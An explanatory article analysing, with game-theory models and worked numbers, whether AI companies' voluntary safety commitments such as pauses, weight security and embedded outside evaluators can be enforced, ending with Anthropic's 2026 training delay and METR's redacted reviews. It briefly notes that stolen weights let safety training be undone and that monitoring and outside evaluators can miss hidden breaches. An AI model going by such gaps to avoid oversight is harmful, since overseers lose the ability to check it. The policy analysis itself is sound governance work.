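# Outside options and whether voluntary AI safety commitments can be enforced

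## What voluntary AI safety commitments are and what an outside option is

A voluntary AI safety commitment is a public promise of restraint or care that no law requires an AI company to make. Companies have promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, guard them against theft, hold back releases and, in some cases, stop training. No court or regulator can punish a company for breaking most of these promises. Whether companies keep them therefore depends a good deal on outside options. In economics, a party's outside option is the best result it can get by leaving or breaking an arrangement.

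Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published the first company policy of this kind in September 2023. Sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish similar policies, and four more joined later. METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests AI models, lists twelve companies with a published policy by December 2025 in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The newest joint promise is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. It is one page long and calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. President Trump described it as "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), but it creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech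 Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*).

Some commitments that companies made voluntarily now have legal backing. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI traces parts of California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act to the companies' own frameworks, and SB 53 now requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework of their own. So "voluntary" describes how a commitment began, even if the law now backs it. Anthropic still presents its policy as a voluntary framework and covers its statutory duties in separate documents.

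### What a frontier AI company depends on

A frontier AI company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, trains models at or near the highest level of capability. The model first learns from an enormous amount of text and other data, a stage called pretraining. The developer then uses reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for doing tasks well. The company usually sells access to the finished model over the internet and keeps the model itself on machines it owns or rents.

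All this takes people, model weights and compute. The people are researchers and engineers who know which methods work and which failed, and they carry much of that knowledge in their heads.

The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's permission, and copying the file costs almost nothing. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who has the weights may be able to undo that training. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) treats this as a separate problem from users tricking a model into answering.

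Compute means the chips and data centres that companies use to train and run models. It is expensive and slow to build. A data centre stays in one place, but its owner can rent it to someone else.

These inputs can partly replace one another. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI increasingly helps build the next generation of AI. If that is right, a rival with a strong model's weights and enough chips to run many copies of it needs fewer experts than before.

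### What companies promise and what it costs them

Publishing information is the least demanding commitment. Anthropic has promised to publish regular Risk Reports on its models, with sensitive details redacted, which takes staff time and can be awkward when the findings are bad. Testing requires more, though how much more depends on the test. A set of chemistry or biology questions is quick to run, while an experiment in which volunteers attempt harmless laboratory versions of the steps in making a weapon, with a model advising them, takes far more money and time.

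Securing the weights is an ongoing expense, and it can hinder the company's own researchers by making it harder to access the models they work on. Monitoring models during training is also an ongoing expense. OpenAI estimated that monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored, Liu Xiaojie (2026) reported in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

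Other promises reduce a company's sales. A company that delays a release has already paid for the model and earns nothing from it while rivals sell theirs. A pause is a temporary stop to training or releasing more capable models. Pausing training is likely to hurt most, because it can delay later products as well. There were two such pauses in the second half of 2026. In August OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models meant for release, and it kept its largest planned run on hold after that. In November Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve its security and its methods for making the model behave as people intend. Amodei called six weeks substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*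 (2026).

Amodei calls his policy pacing, which means slowing capability gains without stopping development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay that announced the delay, Amodei (2026) called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". By the definition above, the delay is still a pause, though a short one that affects a single model.

The promises that are most expensive to keep are only somewhat rarer than the others. Of the twelve policies that METR compared, eleven included measures to secure model weights, nine set conditions for halting a release, and eight set conditions for halting development. (The comparison used an Anthropic policy that the company has since rewritten.) The halting promises are probably this common partly because they are conditional, so a company gives up nothing on the day it makes one.

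Such promises take an if-then form. In the version that the Carnegie Endowment published, if a model has capability X, then safeguards Y must be in place, and the company will delay release or development if it needs time to prepare them. People who think X is decades away can agree to this alongside people who expect it next year, because the first group expects to have to do little beyond testing. The Seoul companies accepted a joint version. Each would define risk thresholds and, according to *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, would in the extreme not develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below them.

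A responsible scaling policy (RSP) is a company's published rules on which safeguards it needs before building or releasing more capable models. Anthropic uses that name, while OpenAI calls its version the Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind calls its version the Frontier Safety Framework.

Larkfield, an invented company, has a policy that covers only the danger that a model could guide someone with no engineering training through shutting down a regional power grid. Larkfield tests each new model by having twenty untrained volunteers attack a simulated grid with the model's help. If five or more succeed, Larkfield must meet two conditions before releasing the model. Hired testers must have spent a month trying and failing to get such help from the public version, and the weights must be behind security that a criminal gang could not break. Until it meets both conditions, Larkfield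 does not release the model or train a larger one.

In spring, one volunteer succeeds, and Larkfield puts the model on sale. In autumn, seven succeed with the new model. The security is ready, but the hired testers get past the other safeguards in four days, so Larkfield keeps the model off the market. A month later, a rival starts selling one that is just as capable. Until that autumn, Larkfield had only needed to do some testing to keep its promise, but now it is losing customers.

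Larkfield also picked the number five, ran the test and judged the result, and it can rewrite the policy. Real companies can rewrite their policies too. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a designated officer propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic issued nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. The early ones contained a unilateral commitment to pause, which binds a company whatever its rivals do. In the versions since February 2026, the firmest promises of delay depend on where competitors stand. A matched commitment is a promise that binds one company only if named others do the same.

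### Three kinds of outside option

A nurse earns £40,000 a year and has told her manager that she will stay through the winter. Another hospital offers her £44,000. The offer is an outside option, but her manager has reason to worry only if it is credible, meaning that it is better for her than staying and she would really take it. Suppose the longer commute would cost her £2,000, and she counts the damage to her reputation from breaking her word as a loss of another £3,000. Leaving is then worth £39,000 to her, so she stays. If she counts the damage as only £1,000, leaving is worth £41,000, and her manager should expect to lose her. The manager can still keep her by raising her pay to £42,000, even though the rival offer has not changed.

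When an AI company makes a promise, it matters a lot whose outside option we mean. Anthropic's six-week delay is a useful example.

Anthropic itself could have broken its word and started pretraining in December. It would have gained several weeks in a close race and lost whatever its reputation for keeping promises is worth with staff, customers and governments. The nurse's calculation applies directly to the company's own gain from breaking its word.

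The people and firms that Anthropic relies on have options of their own, and they can use them even if Anthropic is entirely sincere about its commitments. A researcher who wants to train the largest models now can take a job at a rival. Customers can switch to another model, investors can sell, and a supplier can offer its chips to a different buyer. If enough of them leave because Anthropic keeps its commitments, it may lose the means to keep them. Shareholders did not react that way at first. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, according to ABC News, although one day's price can move for many reasons. These options can also encourage restraint. Amodei recalls asking recruits who had joined because of some responsible practice to tell the companies they had turned down, and says those companies then became much more interested in the practice.

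Developers who never promised anything have no arrangement to leave or break, so they are free to carry on. How much that matters depends on how far behind they are. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, so an outsider could close a noticeable part of that lead during a six-week delay. The same delay would matter little if the outsider were three years behind.

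Calling all of these a "race" can obscure the fact that they need different remedies. A fine for breaking a promise changes the company's incentives but doesn't stop a researcher from resigning. Better pay may keep the researcher but doesn't constrain a foreign developer. They are still linked, because staff who dislike a pause can escape it only if some other employer is not pausing. Each capable outside developer therefore also makes it more credible that staff will leave.

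### Joining, complying and having an effect

The easiest thing to find out about an arrangement is who has joined, since signing is public, but membership is easy to overrate. Companies that plan to change nothing will sign a text that requires little of them, so a long list of signatories may reflect weak terms more than the companies' willingness to change.

It is harder to tell whether the companies that joined keep their promises. Twenty companies had signed the Seoul commitments by the time METR found twelve published policies. Anyone can check whether a company has published a policy, but much of the rest happens inside the company. Liu reported that after OpenAI's pause in August 2026, some internet users asked what evidence outsiders could ever see that the company had finished its safety work, and others suspected that "paused for safety" might become a cover story for training runs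 that had gone badly. Anthropic's answer is to give outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's, which Amodei calls the key step for verifying any promise to slow down.

Even perfect compliance may not reduce the total amount of risky activity. The usual measure of this is leakage, the share of one party's restraint that others offset by increasing their own activity. If a company cuts its activity by *R* and others increase theirs by *O* in response, leakage is *O*/*R* and the total falls by *R* − *O*. Suppose a company gives up a training run that would have used 100 units of compute, and rivals rent the idle chips, hire some of the company's researchers and do 70 units of extra training. Leakage is then 70 percent, and the total falls by 30 units. If leakage exceeded 100 percent, the total would rise.

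However, compute is only a proxy for danger. If the 70 units went to a developer with much weaker safeguards, the world could be worse off even though less training took place. The three matters can also diverge in the other direction. One company acting alone could have a large effect if nobody else were near its level. An agreement that every signatory obeyed could have almost no effect if the signatories would have behaved the same way without it.

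Amodei thinks one company's restraint can last and spread, because recruits and customers reward it and rivals then copy it. Anthropic's own policy, however, commits it to delay for the strictest safeguards only if it is clearly in the lead or its close competitors also have strong safety measures. Others think only law and control over the inputs to AI development can make restraint last. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, doubts that even a national slowdown would be enough, since he expects safety to take many years of slower progress and the American lead over China is far shorter than that.

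## The game theory of promises that enforce themselves

A promise is self-enforcing if each party does better by keeping it than by breaking it, even with no outside enforcer. Economists have studied such promises between employers and workers, governments and their creditors, firms in a cartel and countries in a treaty. Three results from that work, along with some arithmetic about leakage, bear on whether an AI company's restraint can last. The numbers below are illustrations, not estimates for any real company. They show whether a change, such as a better offer from a rival, makes restraint easier or harder to sustain, and sometimes how sudden the effect is.

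### When an outside offer changes a deal

Two parties can share 100 once they agree how to split it. They take turns making offers, and each refusal delays agreement by a round, which makes the 100 worth one percent less to both. The party that goes first can keep 50.25. The other accepts the remaining 49.75 because, by refusing, it could at best keep 50.25 a round later, which is worth only 49.75 now. The less value they lose with each round of delay, the closer they get to an equal split.

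Suppose two parties would split 100 equally, and one of them gets an offer of 30 from somebody else. They still split the 100 equally. The party with the offer can't demand the 30 plus half of the remaining 70, for a total of 65, because the other party has no reason to believe it would give up 50 to get 30. If the offer is 60, the party would leave for it, so the other party has to match it and the split becomes 60–40.

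The outside option principle holds that only credible outside options affect a negotiation (Cunyat 1998, *Strategic Negotiations and Outside Options*). Abreu and Manea, in *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle*, give a formula for a seller with two possible buyers. If one buyer values the good at *h* and the other at a lower *l*, a patient seller gets the larger of *h*/2 and *l*. Shaked and Sutton (1984), in *Involuntary Unemployment as a Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, analysed a firm that can replace its workers with unemployed people, but only with some friction, which puts employed workers in a different position from the unemployed.

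A company in a joint pause might threaten to leave unless the others relax the terms. The others can ignore the threat as long as the company would do worse outside. Suppose the company's payoff from the pause is 50. If its outside option, the payoff from leaving, improves from 10 to 45, the terms stay the same, and an observer could easily conclude that outside options don't matter. But if the outside option improves from 50 to 60, the others have to give up 10 to keep the company in the pause.

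Laboratory evidence on the principle is mixed. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An Outside Option Experiment*, compared it with the rule that gives the party 65 in the example above, and the principle predicted the outcomes well. Kahn and Murnighan (1993), in *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options*, varied more features of the bargaining at once, and their data largely refuted the game-theoretic predictions. For example, players without an outside option demanded more than predicted. Still, behaviour tended to differ more between two situations when the theory predicted a larger difference, so the principle probably predicts the direction of a change better than the exact split.

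The 60 in the example was a firm offer. Abreu and Manea show that if 60 is instead only the most a second buyer would pay, bargaining can end at any price between 50 and 100, sometimes after costly delay. A rival's general interest in hiring someone is therefore weaker evidence of a credible option than a signed job offer.

### When it pays to keep a promise

A safety promise is harder than the one-time deal between the two parties above because the company has to keep it with every new model.

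Say that keeping the promise is worth *c* to the company in each round. Breaking it is worth *d* once, after which nobody trusts the company and it gets its outside option, *v*, in every later round. The company gives each round a weight of δ relative to the one before, where δ is between 0 and 1 and a more patient company has a higher δ. Keeping the promise for ever is then worth *c*/(1 − δ), and breaking it now is worth *d* + δ*v*/(1 − δ). The first is at least as large as the second when

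δ ≥ (*d* − *c*)/(*d* − *v*).

The table uses *c* = 3 and *d* = 5. Its last two columns show the total payoff from each choice for a company with δ = 0.8.

| Outside option *v* | Lowest δ at which the promise holds | Total from keeping it | Total from breaking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 15 | 9 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 15 | 13 |
| 2.8 | 0.91 | 15 | 16.2 |
| 3 | 1 | 15 | 17 |

The immediate gain from breaking the promise is 2 in every row, but the later loss shrinks as the outside option improves. When *v* reaches 3, the company loses nothing later, so no δ below 1 is enough to make it keep its promise. A company with δ = 0.8 keeps its promise if its outside option is worth at most 2.5.

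This δ depends on both a company's patience and the chance that there will be a next round. *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1994), which studies promises between a firm and its workers, gives a simple way to convert the chance that the relationship ends into a higher discount rate. A company that discounts the next round by 5 percent has a δ of about 0.95, high enough for it to keep the promise even at *v* = 2.8. If there is also a 20 percent chance each round that the AI race ends, its δ falls to 0.76, which is still high enough at *v* = 2 but not at 2.8.

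This calculation assumes that the company gets nothing after the race ends, whether or not it kept its promise. If breaking the promise could win the race for good, the one-off gain would be far larger. With *d* = 20 and *v* = 1, the threshold is 0.89 instead of 0.5.

A known end date makes a promise even harder to sustain. In the last round the company has no future trust to lose, so it breaks the promise. Everyone expects that, so the company has no trust to protect in the round before either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Milchtaich and Weiss (2002), in *Acquired Cooperation in Finite-Horizon Games*, describe one way to avoid this. If cooperating gradually makes cheating less attractive, the parties may still want to cooperate near the end, which gives them something to lose earlier on. A company that has hired and organised its staff around a safety policy might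 be in this position, though cheating could instead become more attractive if the policy gets more expensive each year.

Others also have to notice the breach. In *On International Cooperation*, a survey of models of climate agreements, Harstad (2024) adds a probability *q* that they do. In the example with *v* = 1, if a breach that nobody notices at once stays secret, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.67 when others catch half of all breaches, and to 0.91 when they catch one in ten. With perfect detection, outside options of 2 and 2.8 would give the same thresholds. Being able to hide a breach therefore has the same effect as a better outside option, so it matters a lot whether outside evaluators can see what a company is doing.

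Harstad also lets the others forgive the company after some number of rounds. If they trust it again after two bad rounds, the threshold in the same example is 0.62. If they trust it again after one, the company loses 2 in the next round, which offsets the 2 it gained only if it is completely patient.

### Why reputation may not be enough

Everything above depends on *v*, and therefore on how much worse a company's position becomes after it breaks its word. A bad reputation hurts a company only if those who still deal with it give it worse terms, so the common argument that a company will keep its promises to protect its reputation depends on that condition.

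Bulow and Rogoff (1989), in *Sovereign Debt*, worked this out for small countries that borrow abroad. At the time, a common theory held that such countries repay because a default would shut them out of future lending. Bulow and Rogoff consider a country that borrows to get through bad years and whose lenders can't sue it or seize its assets. If it defaults, its only punishment is that nobody will lend to it on trust again.

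A country that defaults can still save, however. Banks and insurers abroad will take its money in advance and pay out in bad years, because their own courts make them honour the contract. If the country stops repaying when its debt is at its peak relative to its future income, it can use part of the money it would have repaid to buy the same protection against bad years, and keep the rest. It is then better off defaulting. Lenders can foresee this, so they never lend on reputation.

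Direct penalties change the result. If creditors can disrupt the country's trade, for example, they can safely lend it up to the value of that threat. Bulow and Rogoff also accept that a default might damage the country's other relationships, but the cost of that damage then limits lending. If the existing lenders offer something that is hard to replace, the limit is the real cost of switching to new ones.

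For an AI company, the equivalent of a new lender is a customer, investor or recruit who doesn't care about the broken promise. If there are enough of them, *v* is almost as large as *c*. In the earlier example, if switching partners lowers the payoff by 0.2 per round, *v* is 2.8 and the threshold is 0.91.

The analogy isn't exact, because a country can buy insurance with cash, while a company that has misled a government may not be able to regain its trust however much it spends. The theorem also requires many competing lenders who can observe what the country does. Even so, the theorem is a good reason to ask exactly what a company would lose, and for how long, before relying on its reputation to enforce its commitments.

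The outside option can be even better for someone whose reputation doesn't follow them. *Voluntarily Separable Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara, 2009) models a large population in which anyone can cheat a partner, leave and start again with a stranger who knows nothing about it. If everyone trusted new partners immediately, a cheat could take 5 from each of them and never suffer for it. In the paper's simplest solution, new partners go through a probation period in which neither cooperates, so cheats have to go through probation again each time they leave.

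With payoffs of 3 for cooperating, 5 for cheating and 1 during probation, a single round of probation is never enough to deter cheating. Two rounds are enough if δ is at least 0.62, and three if it is at least 0.54. However long probation lasts, the threshold stays above the 0.5 that applies when partners can't leave. A population in which some people trust early and others don't can do somewhat better, because anyone who leaves a good partner risks getting a bad one. *Voluntarily Separable Prisoner's Dilemma with Reference Letters* shows that letters from former partners also shorten probation, even though nobody can verify their contents.

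The model fits people better than well-known AI companies, which can't become strangers in this way. A researcher who ignored safety rules at one company may be able to join another without anyone there knowing, and a group that leaves to found a new company starts without a record of broken promises.

A third way to improve the outside option is to improve the law. Baker and colleagues consider a firm that promises workers a bonus for good work that no court could measure. The firm can also sign an enforceable contract based on a cruder measure, such as the number of items produced. If it cheats workers out of the bonus, they stop believing its informal promises but still work under the formal contract. The better that contract is, the less the firm loses by cheating. In one of their examples, with a discount rate of 8 percent, the firm can't credibly promise any informal bonus unless the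 formal measure is fairly inaccurate. Good formal contracts can even rule out an informal promise that would have worked perfectly without them.

A government safety certificate that every AI company can get would reassure customers about all certified companies, including one that has just broken a stricter voluntary promise. Suppose the certificate raises the value of keeping the promise from 3 to 3.5 and the outside option from 1 to 3. The company is better off whether it keeps the promise or breaks it, but the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.75, so the promise is less likely to survive. That may be a good trade if the certificate requires enough, but it would be a bad one if the certificate requires much less than the promise did.

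Improving the formal contract can also have the opposite effect. If the contract is too weak to be worth using alone, improving it makes the relationship more valuable without giving the firm anything better to fall back on, and Baker and colleagues find that the firm can then promise a larger informal bonus. In the AI example, if the certificate raised *c* to 3.5 but companies that broke their promises lost it, *v* would stay at 1 and the threshold would fall to 0.375. The effect therefore depends heavily on whether a company that breaks its voluntary promises keeps the benefits of the formal system.

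### When a kept promise does little good

Because of leakage, even a company that keeps its promise may achieve little. Let *B* be the value of the risk that a pause would remove if nobody else reacted, and let *C* be the cost of the pause. A share λ of the paused activity moves to other developers, where each unit is *m* times as risky as it was before. The moved activity puts back λ*m* of the risk, so the net value of the pause is

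*B*(1 − λ*m*) − *C*.

With *B* = 10 and *C* = 4, a pause is worth 4 if a fifth of the activity moves to developers who are just as careful (λ = 0.2 and *m* = 1). If two fifths moves to developers who are 1.5 times as risky (λ = 0.4 and *m* = 1.5), the pause is worth nothing, because it removes 4 units of risk at a cost of 4. If those developers are twice as risky, it removes only 2 units at the same cost. Above λ*m* = 1, a pause raises total risk, and the company still bears the cost of pausing.

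The earlier example of a cancelled training run has λ = 0.7. With these values of *B* and *C*, such a pause would have a net value of −1 if the rivals were as careful as the company. If they were 1.5 times as risky, λ*m* would be 1.05, and the pause would make the world slightly more dangerous.

Both numbers can also be favourable. If the work moves to a more careful developer, *m* is below 1. If rivals respond by also holding back, λ is negative. At λ = −0.2 and *m* = 1, the pause is worth 8. Much of the disagreement about unilateral pauses is about the sign and size of λ.

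Cartels show one way leakage arises. d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues (1983), in *On the stability of collusive price leadership*, study firms that jointly cut their output to raise the price. Firms outside the cartel sell at the higher price too, so they produce more. With the demand and costs in their worked example, the one outsider in a four-firm industry replaces 20 percent of a three-firm cartel's cut. In a ten-firm industry, the seven outsiders replace about 41 percent of a three-firm cartel's cut. This mechanism need not be the main one in AI, where rivals may be short of chips or already training as fast as they can.

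The formula leaves out timing, which matters for a short pause. Rivals need time to rent chips and hire people, so λ could be low for a six-week pause and much higher for a year-long one. The formula also assumes that risk adds up unit by unit. If most of the danger comes from whichever developer first builds a system with a particular capability, moving a small amount of work to that developer could affect risk much more than the formula predicts.

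### How many companies will pause together

*B* and *C* also fall on different people. The company that pauses bears most of the cost, while everyone shares the reduction in risk. Suppose four companies are deciding whether to pause. Pausing costs a company 4 and gives each of the four, including itself, a benefit of 1.5. No company will pause alone, since it would lose 4 and gain 1.5. If all four paused, each would get 6 in benefits at a cost of 4, for a net gain of 2.

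Companies can form a group that does whatever is best for its members taken together. Two members get a combined 3 from each pause, which is less than 4, so a group of two doesn't pause. Three members get a combined 4.5, so a group of three does.

| Companies in the group | Does the group pause? | Each member gets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Yes | 0.5 | 4.5 |
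| 4 | Yes | 2 | – |

A group of three is stable. If a member left, the remaining two would stop pausing, and the departing member's payoff would fall from 0.5 to 0. The outsider doesn't want to join either, because its payoff would fall from 4.5 to 2. A group of four isn't stable, because any member can leave and get 4.5 instead of 2 while the other three carry on pausing.

Now put a penalty of 2.5 on any company outside the group. Leaving the group of four would then give a company 4.5 − 2.5 = 2, the same as staying, so four becomes stable. A slightly larger penalty would make staying strictly better. In practice somebody has to impose the penalty, and doing so may be costly. If the members would rather let the outsider off than pay that cost, the threat isn't credible and the group shrinks back to three. (Governments have tried trade penalties of this kind in some treaties.)

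This way of testing a group comes from d'Aspremont and colleagues. They call a cartel internally stable if no member gains by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider gains by joining. Outsiders always earn more than members in their model, but a cartel can still be stable because a member who leaves also brings the price down. With the demand and costs from their example, and profits multiplied by 1,000, each member of a three-firm cartel in a four-firm industry earns 145 and the outsider earns 169. A member who left would earn only 142, and an outsider who joined would earn only 167. Three is the only stable size in that example however many firms there are, so in a large industry the stable cartel includes only a tiny share of the firms.

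The number three appears again in a standard model of climate treaties, in which countries choose how much pollution to cut and each further cut costs more than the last. Harstad shows that in a treaty with *n* members, staying is worth (*n* − 1)²/2 to each member and leaving is worth (*n* − 1)(*n* − 2), in the same units. At *n* = 3 both are worth 2, but at *n* = 4 leaving is worth 6 and staying only 4.5. The comparison doesn't depend on how harmful the pollution is, because greater harm raises both values by the same proportion. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) used two models of treaties that no third party can enforce, and found in both that such treaties achieve little when many countries share the resource.

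Real treaties often have far more than three members. One possible reason is that countries look further ahead than the model allows. A member thinking of leaving may expect others to follow, which makes leaving less attractive. Harstad reports stable sizes of 3, 5, 8, 13 and 20 for countries that think this way. In the AI example, if there were at least six companies, a group of six could hold together for the same reason. Each member would get 5, while a company that left would expect others to leave until only three members remained, and would then get 4.5.

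A treaty can also hold more members if each agrees to do less. In Harstad's model, each country counts the benefits to other members at only a fraction *w* of their full value. The largest stable treaty has 1 + 2/*w* members, which is three at full weight, five at half weight and nine at quarter weight. The larger, weaker treaty can leave its members better off in total in this model. The same isn't guaranteed for AI, because there are only a handful of leading companies and a weak pause by all of them might not prevent much.

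Unlike the cartel model, the four-company example and the climate model assume that outsiders act as they would have without an agreement. Suppose the four-company example included leakage, so that whenever any of the four stays out, it replaces 20 percent of what the others give up, at the same level of risk. Each pause is then worth 1.2 to every company instead of 1.5. Three members get a combined 3.6 from each pause, which is less than its cost, so a group of three no longer pauses. Leakage of just over 11 percent is enough to produce this result.

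But now a company that leaves the group of four ends the whole pause and gets 0 instead of 2, so the full group is stable without any penalty. Leakage can help hold a complete pause together because it makes a partial one useless. The same logic could support a matched commitment, provided the named companies include everyone who could take up the work.

The examples also assume that members keep their word. Harstad points out that getting them to do so may be harder than getting them to join. If a company openly stays out, the others adjust from the start, but a company that joins and cheats benefits from their restraint until they notice. In the group of four without leakage, a company that cheats gets 4.5 that round, against 2 for keeping its word. If the pause then ends for good and everyone gets 0, the earlier formula gives a threshold of 0.56. In the group of three, where a company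 that cheats gets 3 instead of 0.5, the threshold is 0.83. Members of the larger group can be less patient and still keep their word, because they lose more when the pause ends.

The other three may not want to end the pause, though, because they still get 0.5 each by continuing without the cheat. Their threat to stop therefore isn't credible. If they continue, the cheat gets 4.5 in every later round too and has no reason to keep its promise, however patient it is. In the group of three, the two remaining members would stop. Barrett deals with this problem in one of his models by allowing only punishments that the other countries wouldn't want to renegotiate afterwards.

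Finally, the four companies in this example are identical, unlike real ones. Suppose one company is ahead of the others and a pause costs it 5 instead of 4. In a group of three, its pause is worth only 4.5 to the members combined, so they wouldn't ask it to pause. The other two would then be pausing at a loss and would soon leave. The only stable group of three therefore excludes the leader. The leader gets 4.5 from the others' restraint while it keeps developing the most capable models. Harstad notes that differences between countries often make stable treaties smaller and that payments between members can help. If the leader joined the other three and paused too, its payoff would fall from 4.5 to 1, while each follower's would rise from 0.5 to 2. Together the followers would gain 4.5 and the leader would lose 3.5, so they could pay it enough to join and still have 1 left over.

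## The view that one company's restraint can hold and spread

In the last example, the leading company was the only one that lost by joining the pause. Amodei thinks the leader is also the company that can do most to make restraint spread. In his "race to the top", a company adopts a responsible practice and shows that it can still succeed, and market pressure then pushes its rivals to adopt the practice too. If he is right, leakage can be negative. He accepts that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom, but he thinks people underestimate the opposite pressure because it works through many separate decisions that nobody coordinates.

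### How recruits could spread a safety practice

In this account, practices spread between companies mainly through recruits. Amodei says that once a few recruits have told the companies they turned down which practice led them to go elsewhere, those companies take more interest "almost without fail".

Suppose two companies compete for 100 recruits, each worth £1 million to whoever hires them. Eighty don't care about a certain safety practice and split evenly. The other 20 will choose the company that has the practice if only one does, and otherwise split evenly. The practice costs £5 million.

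If neither company has the practice, each hires 50 people. If one adopts it, at a cost of £5 million, that company hires 60 people and its rival 40. The ten extra recruits are worth £10 million. The rival can then win back ten recruits by spending £5 million as well. Once both have the practice, each hires 50 again and is £5 million worse off than at the start. Yet neither will drop it, because that would save £5 million but lose recruits worth £10 million.

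The practice holds here because staff can go elsewhere. If the 20 had no choice of employer, neither company would have a commercial reason to adopt it. Staff who can leave undermine a promise when they want to escape it, but here they want the promise kept, so a company that doesn't make it risks losing them.

In the same example, neither company would adopt the practice if it cost £12 million. If the practice were a pause, some recruits might avoid a company that adopted it. With 20 people who prefer a company that pauses and 30 who prefer one that doesn't, the pausing company would hire 45 and its rival 55. Cheap practices should therefore spread more easily than expensive ones, and practices that researchers find frustrating may not spread at all.

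The direct evidence for the mechanism is mostly Amodei's own recollection, and where he describes the pattern he doesn't name the practice, calling it only "X". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries that job candidates may praise X to seem a good fit for Anthropic, in which case rivals would be copying something that wins fewer recruits than they think. But CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, argues at length that the company's strategy is deeply flawed and still accepts that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

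Amodei says a similar process sometimes works through customers and the media. A hospital might choose a model because its maker publishes detailed risk reports, and tell the losing bidder why. Press coverage would let many more customers and recruits compare companies, and would make it awkward for a company to explain why it lacked a practice its rival had.

Customers can also discourage restraint. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Amodei says that Anthropic's safeguards against biological misuse are so strict that biologists joke about them, and that rivals sometimes use this strictness to win sales. Business customers also like predictable release schedules, which delays disrupt.

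Amodei thinks the race to the top works to some extent for any company but much better for the leader. He admits a tension, because staying in front also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is then running two races, one towards better practices and one towards superintelligence. If even the best practices are inadequate, as he believes, that is a bad trade, particularly since a company could encourage better practices from second place.

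### What Anthropic did in the autumn of 2026

On 12 September Amodei committed Anthropic to having embedded evaluators, outsiders with employee-like access, whatever its rivals did. Under his plan, the evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess the training process as well as the finished models. He compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

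Six days later Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as one of its evaluators. The two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Anthropic conceded in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that nobody had yet set standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. On 15 October, it announced a team from METR in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The team's six members had company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions, but it can require METR to remove some sensitive details.

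On 5 November, METR published two reviews of Anthropic. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. So METR can disagree with Anthropic in public. But in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster. That worry is sensible, but the redactions mean that readers have to take much of METR's judgement on trust.

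Anthropic went further on 30 November, when Amodei announced that it would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. The company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. The delay doesn't cover smaller research projects, which Amodei expects to make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time, according to Rojas (2026) in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. It also doesn't affect models already on sale, and Anthropic had released its two newest only three weeks before.

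Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees from its pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (running trained models) teams to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It had already moved dozens of people from those teams indefinitely in the previous months.

As a third step, Anthropic will wait 14 days, on a trial basis, after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research meant to make later models more capable. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that Amodei sees this as a small start towards a speed limit on AI that improves itself. He wants the law to require a wait of more than 60 days.

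Amodei also disclosed some limits on finished models. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models to let safety and security catch up. Rojas adds that Anthropic made better classifiers, the filters that detect misuse, the condition for resuming, and that it also restricted internal use of one model until it had tested it further.

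Anthropic's model releases are public, but hardly anyone outside the company can see when a pretraining run starts, what 100 engineers are working on or which model a researcher is using. The six embedded evaluators are the outsiders best placed to check, but they may find that hard in a company of Anthropic's size.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

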